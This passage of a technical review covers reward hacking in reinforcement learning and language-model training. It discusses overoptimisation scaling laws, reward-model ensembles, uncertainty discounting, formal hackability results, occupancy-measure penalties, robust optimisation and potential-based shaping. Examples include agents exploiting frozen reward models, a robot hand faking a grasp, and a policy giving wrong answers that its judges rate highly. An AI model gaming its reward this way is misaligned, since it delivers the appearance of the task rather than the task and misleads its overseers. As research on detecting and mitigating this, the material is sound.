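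Testing a reward model only on held-out comparisons from the original policy would therefore miss most of the risk. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, argues that the model must also be reliable in the regions the policy will move into during optimisation.

### Atari agents and a frozen reward

In an experiment reported in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, researchers froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. The frozen models did not give significantly better results in any game than models trained alongside the agent, although a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. Results were much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the new agents found behaviour that dramatically raised the predicted reward while the game score collapsed.

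The reward models had matched the game score well over long stretches of play but less closely over short ones, and the researchers think the agents exploited rewards that came at slightly the wrong time. The labels also covered at most 340,000 of the 50 million steps in a full run, which used 6,800 labels on pairs of 25-step clips.

### Measuring overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as a language model optimises a learned one. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, and used its score as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by marking the response with the higher gold score as the better one. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up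 to 90,000 of these labels.

They optimised the proxies in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy generates $n$ responses and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the policy itself trains on the proxy score. They measured how far each method moved the policy with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the new policy's output probabilities with the original policy's. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, these curves fitted the gold score:

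$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$R$ is the average gain in gold score over the original policy. The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gain per unit of distance, and $\beta$ describes how quickly further optimisation reduces it. Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

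Gao and colleagues chose these formulas to fit the data rather than deriving them from a theory. The reinforcement learning formula is probably wrong close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. But the best-of-$n$ formula, chosen using values of $n$ up to 1,000, correctly predicted the results for values up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their gains lasted longer. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, but two sizes are too few to show whether policy size matters in general. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, larger agents exploited their proxies more.

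Random error in the proxy explains part of the lost reward. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. Then the expected true reward of a response with proxy score $\hat x$ is

$$E[X \mid \hat x] = \hat x\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the score is a gain in true reward, and the other half comes from selecting responses that the proxy overrates. But under this formula the true reward never falls as the score rises, so noise of this kind cannot explain the decline after the peak. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, and the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

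The experiment covers only the gap between the proxy and its labels. When people provide the labels, there is also a gap between what they choose and what they want, which cannot be measured with a gold model.

### Later measurements

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, and the curve used for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, the decline can begin before training has gone through the data once.

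Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. The allowed divergence should therefore grow with $\log M$. If it grows more slowly, the policy misses available gains, and if it grows faster, it risks overoptimisation.

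They tested how the peak gain depends on $M$, the number of comparisons, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The gain closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, which implies steeply diminishing returns. On this curve, matching the improvement from 600 to 300,000 comparisons a second time would take a total of about 1.2 billion. The exact shape is less certain, because plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy, explaining 99.0% of the variation against 99.2% for the square root, although the square root fitted better for the larger proxies.

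Aouad and colleagues used 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. They also used no human labels, and they used best-of-$n$ selection and reweighting of sampled responses instead of training policies.

### Fresh labels during training

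One remedy is to keep collecting labels as the policy changes, so that labellers can mark down an exploit once it becomes common. The Atari researchers found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. With continued labelling, performance still dipped temporarily in some runs, especially when the labels were noisy.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their reinforcement learning curve. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same after each retraining and the distances add up, splitting the optimisation into $k$ rounds raises the final gold score by

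$$\beta d \log k$$

Going from one round to three adds $1.10\,\beta d$, and going from three to six adds another $0.69\,\beta d$. In the simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), overoptimisation shrank over successive rounds, but the improvements also began to level off after three, and some overoptimisation remained.

New labels cannot correct an exploit that the labellers don't notice. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained from human feedback, that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without grasping it.

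### Ensembles

Another remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores, for example by averaging them. An output then needs a high score from more than one model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that this reduced overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' setting.

The benefit of an ensemble depends on how different its members are. Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles whose members were pretrained from different random starting points with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, the later training on comparisons. Both kinds did better than single models, and those with separately pretrained members generalised better. Neither eliminated reward hacking, because all the members made some of the same errors.

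*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar limit when several language models judged solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward was smoother than with one judge, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the combined reward kept rising while accuracy fell, so the policy had learned to give wrong answers that the judges collectively scored highly.

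### Discounting uncertain rewards

Designers can also use disagreement as a warning. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains five estimates of each action's value and collects reward ratings from three simulated annotators. The agent usually chooses the action with the highest adjusted score:

$$J = \frac{\mu}{1+\sigma_m+\sigma_h}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the five estimates, $\sigma_m$ is their standard deviation, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the annotators' ratings. The general formula has an adjustable weight for each kind of disagreement, and Singha sets both weights to 1 in the main experiments. Around the trap, $\sigma_h$ reached about 1.25, enough on its own to cut a score by more than half.

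The main test was a grid world with a goal worth 10 and traps that wrongly pay 4 on every visit. On a 10 × 10 grid, a standard agent visited the traps 4,289.5 times on average over the last 100 episodes, and the discounting agent 274 times, a reduction of 93.6%. On a smaller grid, Singha removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Version | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Standard agent | 16.2 |
| Both kinds of disagreement measured, no discounting | 13.5 |
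| Discounting by annotator disagreement only | 9 |
| Discounting by value disagreement only | 4 |
| Discounting by both | 0 |

The comparison suggests that discounting causes the improvement, and that measuring uncertainty without acting on it does little. But the experiment made the traps easy to detect. One simulated annotator's ratings were five times as noisy at the traps as elsewhere, so disagreement was high where the reward was wrong. Real annotators might all like the trap, in which case $\sigma_h$ would be close to zero.

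The agent also seems not to have reached the goal. On the smaller grid its true return was −4.0, which is exactly the penalty for running to the 40-step time limit at 0.1 per step. An agent that never moved would avoid the trap just as well. Other figures conflict. A second result for the 10 × 10 grid gives 10 trap visits over the last 100 episodes instead of 274. Singha also reports a gap of 3.2 between an observed return of 9.1 and the true return of −4.0, but the difference is 13.1.

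The formula also has a problem when values are negative, because uncertainty then makes a bad action more attractive. With a denominator of 2, an uncertain action worth −10 scores −5 and beats an action that is certain to be worth −6.

### When a second signal helps

Averaging rewards and discounting for disagreement both depend on the rewards having different errors. In the example with three outputs, the learned reward overrates C and selects it. Suppose a second reward is right about A and C but gives B 1.1 instead of 0.6, so that it selects B. The averages are 0.9 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.7 for C, so averaging selects A, the best output, even though each reward alone selects a worse one. If the second reward also gave C 1.0, C's average would be 1.0 and C would win. Discounting for disagreement would leave C's score unchanged, because the two rewards would agree about it.

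*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same argument for any number of judges. Averaging cancels the errors particular to each judge, but errors common to all of them survive, and disagreement cannot reveal them. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) gives a formula for a simple case, from which it follows that $m$ equally good signals whose errors have correlation $\eta$ are worth as much as

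$$\frac{m}{1+\eta\,(m-1)}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five signals are worth 1.7, and no number of them is worth more than 2. A low correlation is not sufficient either, because signals that rarely err together may still do so on the one output that optimisation finds.

A written reward and a learned one may well err in different places, because the written one comes from a designer's formula and the learned one from judgements of behaviour. Someone who watches the car loop on the race track will object, however large the checkpoint bonus is. But the two rewards can also share an error. In the pandemic simulation, the written reward leaves out political cost, and labellers who see only charts of infections would probably leave it out too, so adding their judgements would not correct the error.

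## When an imperfect reward is safe to optimise

Combining rewards removes some errors but rarely all of them, so designers need to know when they can safely optimise a reward that is still wrong. Skalse and colleagues were the first to define this formally. They call a true reward $r$ and a proxy $\hat r$ hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, with

$$J_{\hat r}(\pi') > J_{\hat r}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_r(\pi') < J_r(\pi)$$

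A proxy reward is hackable on a set of policies if switching from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ in the set raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, which represents what the designers want. If the set contains no such pair, the two rewards are unhackable on it, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward. The definition covers every pair of policies, including poor ones, because nobody can predict which policies training will pass through or where it will stop.

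### A cleaning robot

In Skalse and colleagues' example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy reward gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. The two rewards never rank any two of the robot's eight possible plans in opposite orders. Switching to a plan with a higher proxy reward adds at least one rewarded room and loses at most the kitchen, so the owner is never worse off.

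If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, the pair is hackable. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0, even though the owner values cleaning those two rooms at 2.

Their rule of thumb is that a designer can leave out details that together matter less than any single detail that stays in. The rule can fail when the rooms differ in value. Suppose the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 0.9. The rule then permits a proxy that omits the kitchen. On that proxy, cleaning the bedroom scores 1.5 and cleaning both the attic and the kitchen scores only 1, but their true rewards are 1.5 and 1.9.

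In the example with three rooms worth 1 each, the proxy that omits the kitchen was safe for all eight plans, but it becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and nothing else averages 0.5 on both rewards. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Switching from the kitchen to the attic therefore raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one.

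### All policies, or only some

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, two rewards are unhackable on the set of all stochastic policies only if they are equivalent or one of them is trivial. Equivalent rewards rank every policy in the same order, and a trivial reward gives every policy the same value.

Expected return is a linear function of the occupancy measure, so each reward has one direction of change in behaviour that raises its return fastest. If these directions differ at all between the proxy and the true reward, some direction raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. From almost any stochastic policy, the agent can take a small step in that direction by slightly changing its action probabilities. Considering only policies that are close to optimal under the proxy does not prevent this, because there is still room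 among them for such a step.

A finite set of policies doesn't allow arbitrarily small steps from one policy to another. As long as at least two of the policies have different occupancy measures, every reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable with respect to it but not equivalent to it. The proof changes the true reward gradually until two policies first tie. No pair of policies has reversed order at that point, so the changed reward is a safe proxy. For example, if the three rooms have true rewards of 1, 1.5 and 2, we can lower the proxy's reward for the kitchen from 2 to 1.5 without reversing any ranking of the eight plans. At 1.4, the proxy ranks the bedroom above the kitchen, so it becomes hackable with respect to the true reward.

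Restricting the policies can therefore matter as much as improving the reward. When the agent can choose any stochastic policy, even a very accurate proxy is hackable unless it is equivalent to the true reward, but a crude proxy may be safe when the agent has fewer policies. On the race track, closing the side loop would make the checkpoint bonus harmless without changing any reward. Limiting an agent to a fixed set of skills is a similar restriction. But a finite set of policies guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, and the proxy that rewards only the attic is unsafe even with eight plans.

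The negative result applies to most deep reinforcement learning, because most of it uses stochastic policies with continuously adjustable probabilities. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend training a policy with them in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before deployment.

They also acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It counts a pair as hackable if some policy does badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward, even if training would never find that policy. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process. Hackability also does not measure how much true reward an agent could lose, which a designer with an imperfect proxy would want to know.

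### Correlation under a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues give a looser definition of reward hacking that lets them bound the loss. They begin with a reference policy, such as typical human driving, and call a reward a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The two rewards may differ by any amount elsewhere. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

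This definition covers both hand-specified and learned rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a learned reward's correlation with the true reward is at least 0.9 if its mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most 10% of the true reward's variance there. A proxy can be misspecified without being hackable in this sense, because the policy that maximises it may earn less true reward than the best achievable policy but more than the reference policy.

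To derive their bound, multiply the occupancy measure by $1-\gamma$, so that it sums to 1, and call the result $\mu_\pi$. It gives the share of discounted time that a policy spends on each state and action. Then take each reward, subtract its average under the reference policy and divide by its standard deviation there. Call the results $Z$ for the true reward and $\hat Z$ for the proxy. If their correlation is $\rho$, we can write

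$$\hat Z = \rho Z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\varepsilon$$

where the error $\varepsilon$ has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy and is uncorrelated with $Z$. Averaging over the new policy's behaviour and solving for the true reward gives

$$\mathbb E_\pi[Z] = \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\mathbb E_\pi[\hat Z] - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\mathbb E_\pi[\varepsilon]\Big)$$

The designer can measure the gain in the proxy, $\mathbb E_\pi[\hat Z]$, but not the average error. That error is zero under the reference policy, so it can grow only if the new policy spends its time differently. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

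$$\mathbb E_\pi[\varepsilon] = \sum_{s,a} (\mu_\pi - \mu_{\text{ref}})\,\varepsilon \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_{s,a} \mu_{\text{ref}}\,\varepsilon^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{s,a} \frac{(\mu_\pi-\mu_{\text{ref}})^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}}}$$

The first square root is the standard deviation of $\varepsilon$, which is 1. The sum under the second is the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ between the two occupancy measures, which is large when the new policy spends much of its time where the reference policy rarely goes. Substituting gives the bound:

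$$\mathbb E_\pi[Z] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\mathbb E_\pi[\hat Z] - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

The left side is the improvement in true reward over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations. If the right side is positive, the new policy is better than the reference. The bound holds only if the new policy keeps to states and actions that the reference policy sometimes visits, because otherwise the divergence is infinite.

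### A worked case

We can test the bound on the earlier example with three outputs, because we know its true reward. We use the policy before training as the reference. The learned reward overrates only C and has a correlation of 0.85 with the true reward.

| Optimisation | Change in learned reward | $\chi^2$ | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak ($\lambda = 0.1$) | +0.14 | 0.98 | at least +0.08 | +0.10 |
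| Strong ($\lambda = 0.02$) | +0.23 | 35.9 | at least −0.30 | −0.27 |

With weak optimisation, the learned reward rises by 0.93 standard deviations. The penalty is $\sqrt{(1-0.85^2)\times 0.98} \approx 0.52$, so the true reward must rise by at least $(0.93-0.52)/0.85 \approx 0.48$ standard deviations, or about 0.08 in the original units. With strong optimisation, C's share of outputs rises from 2% to 86%. That change alone adds about 35 to the divergence, and the resulting penalty outweighs the rise in the learned reward.

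The bound suggests a training objective, which is to maximise

$$J_{\hat r}(\pi) - \kappa\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \kappa = \sigma_{\hat r}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

Here $J$ is the average reward under $\mu_\pi$, and $\sigma_{\hat r}$ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. A better proxy needs a smaller penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), estimates the divergence with a second neural network that learns to distinguish the current policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. ORPO then subtracts a penalty from the reward for states and actions that are much more common under the current policy than under the reference policy.

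### States visited and actions chosen

Language model training usually keeps the policy near a reference policy by penalising the KL divergence between their action probabilities. Over many steps, though, small differences in actions can lead to very different states.

Suppose an agent starts in a good state and can move to a bad state that it can never leave, and the proxy wrongly gives more reward in the bad state. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reference policy that moves with probability 1% at each step spends about half its discounted time in each state. A new policy that moves with probability 2% chooses almost the same actions but spends about two thirds of its discounted time in the bad state. At a discount factor of 0.999, probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2% produce the same result. The difference in actions can therefore be as small as we like while the harm stays the same.

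Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar environment, with added states where the rewards agree, to prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward. They also found the effect in the glucose simulation, where a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step let glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range.

The two kinds of penalty are the same for a language model that answers a single prompt, because the whole response counts as one action and the model does not influence which prompt it gets. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the penalties to differ for models that hold conversations or use tools.

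The choice between KL and chi-squared divergence matters even for single responses. If training makes a response 1,000 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, the KL divergence uses the logarithm of that ratio, about 6.9, while the chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself.

### Results on five tasks

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations and on a language model whose true reward was a larger reward model. They added a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears wet. As in the robust-optimisation paper mentioned earlier, the glucose proxy is cost and the true reward is health. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty coefficient for each method. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

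| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as for actions | 9.17 |
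| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

Every proxy was positively correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, yet optimising it without a penalty always led to hacking. The true reward was available for evaluation, so these experiments measured a reduction in reward hacking directly. Penalising the states visited made the largest difference in the glucose simulation, where penalising actions brought no improvement over the reference policy. In traffic, penalising actions did almost as well as penalising states.

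On the language model, the KL and chi-squared divergences gave similar medians, but the chi-squared runs were more consistent. Laidlaw and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini compare the trained models' responses with the reference model's. The chi-squared models won 52% to 54% of comparisons in all five runs. One KL model won only 12%, so it had hacked the proxy despite the penalty. Even the successful runs were only slightly better than the reference model.

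The researchers picked each coefficient by looking at the true reward, which designers normally cannot do, and the choice matters. In traffic, the best coefficient for the chi-squared penalty on states and actions gave −1.15. Half that coefficient gave a similar median, but the spread across runs suggests that at least one had collapsed. A quarter gave −54.35, almost as bad as no penalty. Five times the best coefficient gave −1.85, which beats the reference policy, so too much penalty was much safer than too little in this simulation.

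### Planning for the worst true reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* makes the same assumption about correlation but trains the policy to maximise its return under the worst true reward consistent with that assumption. For any given policy, the worst reward is the one that gives it the lowest return among all reward functions that have correlation $\rho$ with the proxy under the reference policy.

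The adversary's choice has a formula, which we can find by reversing the earlier decomposition. Write the true reward as $\rho \hat Z$ plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times a remainder, and let $g = \mathbb E_\pi[\hat Z]$ be the gain in the proxy. The adversary controls only the remainder, which must be uncorrelated with the proxy, so it cannot use the part of the change in behaviour that raises the proxy. The worst possible change in true reward, in standard deviations, is therefore

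$$\rho\, g - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

This is the exact worst case, so it is never weaker than Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. In the example with three outputs, it gives +0.10 for weak optimisation and −0.27 for strong optimisation. These match the actual changes because, with three outputs, only two rewards have the right correlation, ignoring changes of scale, and the true reward happens to be the worse of the two for these policies.

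The researchers also trained the network that estimates the divergence more thoroughly. They compared their method with ORPO on the same five tasks, in units where the reference policy scores about zero:

| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, robust | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
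| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| Tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |

The robust method did better than ORPO in the worst case on every task, as expected, since it optimises for the worst case. It earned less true reward than ORPO on three of the five tasks, but this comparison favours ORPO because the researchers set ORPO's penalty using the true reward and chose the robust method's $\rho$ by its worst-case score.

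ORPO did worse than the reference policy in the pandemic simulation, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. In their own experiments, it had improved on the reference. With the better-trained network, ORPO's score rose from −1.0 to 1.2, close to the robust method's 1.3, so much of the benefit there seems to come from a more accurate estimate of the divergence. But the same change lowered ORPO's true reward in the traffic simulation from 16.9 to 10.3.

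All the worst-case scores are negative, so none of these policies is guaranteed to beat the reference. The adversary may choose rewards that no designer would have in mind. A second version of the method limits it to weighted sums of known features. Using the proxy's own features, this version's worst-case scores were +0.20 in traffic and +0.65 in the pandemic. The same policies' scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when evaluated with the true reward's features. The guarantee therefore depends on the designer having listed every relevant feature, and the pandemic proxy, for example, omits political cost.

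The methods also all depend on the correlation $\rho$, which nobody can measure without the true reward. For the robust method, $\rho$ was chosen by trying several values, and the chosen values ranged from 0.3 in traffic to 0.9 in glucose. A guarantee calculated with $\rho = 0.9$ is of little use if the real correlation is 0.3.

### When the reference policy is poor

Both methods guarantee at most that the trained policy will do no worse than the reference policy. The trained policy will therefore be close to optimal if the reference policy is, but one that is only slightly better than a terrible reference policy also meets the definition of safety.

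The reference policies in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments were reasonable. They imitated a standard model of human driving, an insulin controller tuned by the simulator's designers, and a mixture of hand-written and real government responses to the pandemic. The tomato robot's reference policy was trained on the true reward and then made to act at random 10% of the time. These results therefore provide little evidence about anchoring to a bad policy.

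Even a reasonable reference policy limits improvement. In traffic and glucose, the best penalty closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, the best of all the penalties reached −10.24, closing only about a fifth of the gap between the reference policy's −12.26 and the −2.65 achieved by training on the true reward.

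The penalty also applies to good discoveries and exploits alike. If the reference driver on the race track never reaches the finish line, the correlation contains no information about finishing, and the bound rules out every policy that finishes. The agent can learn to finish safely only if the driver finishes at least occasionally.

The bound can block an improvement even among familiar states. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this for every correlation between 0 and 1. At a correlation of 0.5, their construction has three situations that are equally common under the reference policy:

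| Situation | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the good action | 1 | 1 |
| Agent takes the bad action | −1 | 0 |
| Agent has no meaningful choice | 0 | −1 |

Always taking the good action raises the average true reward from 0 to 0.67 and the average proxy from 0 to 0.33. The bound still allows a loss of 0.6 standard deviations, and it doesn't guarantee an improvement for any other policy either. An agent trained with the full penalty would do best to stay with the reference policy. The bound has to hold for every true reward with the same correlation with the proxy, and for some of these, always taking the good action would lower the true reward.

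A weaker correlation makes such cases harder to avoid. The gain in the proxy cannot exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations, so the bound can never guarantee more than

$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}{\rho}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

The guaranteed gain is $0.63\sqrt{\chi^2}$ when the proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.9, and $0.15\sqrt{\chi^2}$ when it is 0.3. Larger guaranteed gains require a proxy closer to the true reward, which is a reason to correct the proxy itself, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do with human feedback.

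## Adding designed hints without changing the goal

Designers add shaping rewards when the main reward is correct but too rare to learn from. A badly chosen shaping reward can make the combined reward misspecified, as the checkpoint bonus did on the race track. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for making progress as it learned to ride a bicycle to a goal, and the agent rode in circles to collect that reward over and over. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), this failure prompted a 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell that shows how to add hints without changing which policies are best.

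### A bonus that cancels out

The designer first gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, which is higher for states that look more promising. The hint for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains reward when it enters a promising state and loses reward when it leaves. By the theorem, adding $F$ to a reward function does not change which policies are optimal.

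To prove it, add up the hints along a trajectory $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$ with the usual discounting:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials of all states between the first and last cancel. For example, the potential of $s_1$ enters as $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ when the agent arrives and as $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ when it leaves. As $T$ grows, the first term on the right shrinks to zero, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent cannot influence its starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies does not change.

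On the race track, let the potential be minus the number of steps to the finish, which is −20 at the start and 0 at the line. Every policy then gains 20:

| Behaviour | Main reward only | With the checkpoint bonus | With the potential-based hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the finish | 8.2 | 8.2 | 28.2 |
| Circle forever | 0 | 19.4 | 20 |
| Stay parked at the start | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Finishing still earns more than parking, even though the parked car in the last row earns $-20 \times 0.99 + 20 = 0.2$ at every step for doing nothing. Over an endless episode, those rewards add up to 20 after discounting. The finishing car collects the same 20 on its way to the line and also wins the prize.

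A designer who wants to keep the checkpoint can give it a potential of 1 and every other state a potential of 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent receives 0.99 for reaching the checkpoint and −1 for leaving it one step later. These cancel exactly after discounting, so the agent gains nothing from a lap.

The theorem also has a converse. If a designer knows nothing about how the environment behaves, this is the only form of hint on transitions that is certain to be safe, apart from rescaling the reward. Other hints can be safe in particular environments.

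### What happens without the conditions

The proof requires the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ to approach zero as $T$ grows. In an endless task, it does if the potential is bounded. Suppose instead the state includes a lap counter and the potential doubles with every lap. If discounting over the 5 steps of a lap multiplies the term by 0.95, the term grows by a factor of 1.9 per lap, and the value of circling has no limit.

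If the episode ends after a finite number of steps, the final state's discounted potential remains in the total reward. The standard remedy is to set the potential to zero in every state that ends an episode. Suppose the potential counts steps of progress, from 0 at the start to 19 just before the finish line. The designer sets it to zero at the finish but forgets that a crash also ends the episode. A car that crashes one step short of the finish line then keeps $0.99^{19}\times 19 \approx 15.7$ from the hints, while finishing is worth only 8.2. If the potential were zero after a crash, the car would lose everything it had gained from the hints.

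The potential must also depend on the state alone. If it depends on the action too, the hints from any step onwards add up to $-\Phi(s,a)$, which the agent can change by choosing a different action.

The original theorem assumes a potential that stays fixed during training. Devlin and Kudenko extended it in 2012 to potentials that change, as long as each hint uses the potential current at the moment of departure for $s$ and the one current on arrival for $s'$. A common shortcut breaks this rule. Designers often multiply a hint by a weight that fades as the agent improves. A car might reach the checkpoint while the weight is 1 and collect 0.99. If the weight then halves before the car leaves, it pays back only 0.5. Bahrpeyma gives the safe version, which puts the weight $w_t$ inside the potential:

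$$F_t = \gamma\,w_{t+1}\Phi(s') - w_t\,\Phi(s)$$

### Errors in the main reward survive

By the theorem, a potential-based hint leaves the best policy under the main reward unchanged, even if that reward is wrong. If the checkpoint bonus is part of the main reward, the distance hint raises the value of finishing to 28.2 and of circling to 39.4, so the car still circles. Similarly, no potential can supply the political cost missing from Pan and colleagues' pandemic proxy, because a potential cannot change the best policy.

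The theorem also does not guarantee faster learning. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for a simple learner that keeps a table of action values, potential-based hints have the same effect as starting the table at $\Phi$ instead of zero. The hints therefore serve as an initial guess at the action values, and how much they help depends on how good that guess is.

For policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's parameters directly, the effect may be smaller still. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) prove in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* that potential-based hints leave the average update unchanged and can make individual updates noisier. For example, if an episode has one step and every action has a reward of 1, there is nothing to learn. The updates are random changes, each multiplied by the reward, that average to zero. A potential of 3 at the starting state changes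 the multiplier from 1 to −2 and quadruples the variance, whereas a potential of 1 makes the multiplier 0 and removes the noise.

Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that, with neural networks, adding a constant to the potential affected how well shaping worked, although in theory the constant only shifts every return by the same amount. On the race track, adding 20 to the distance potential changes the parked car's reward from 0.2 per step to zero.

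### Letting the main reward judge the hint

Potential-based shaping makes a hint safe by restricting its form. Gupta and colleagues instead let the designer write any hint and learn how far to trust it. Their agent trains on a mixture:

$$r_\phi(s,a) = \phi_1(s) + \phi_2(s)\,r_{\text{main}}(s,a) + \phi_3(s)\,r_{\text{hint}}(s,a)$$

The algorithm learns all three functions. Where $\phi_3$ is zero the agent ignores the hint, and where it is negative the hint counts in reverse. If $\theta(\phi)$ denotes the policy that results from training on the mixture, the aim is to find

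$$\max_{\phi}\; J_{\text{main}}\big(\theta(\phi)\big)$$

This is a two-level problem, because evaluating one mixture requires training a policy on it. The algorithm, BARFI, works as follows:

1. The agent plays between 30 and 150 episodes, depending on the environment, and trains on the plain sum of main reward and hint.
2. The agent plays three new episodes, and the algorithm scores them by the main reward alone.
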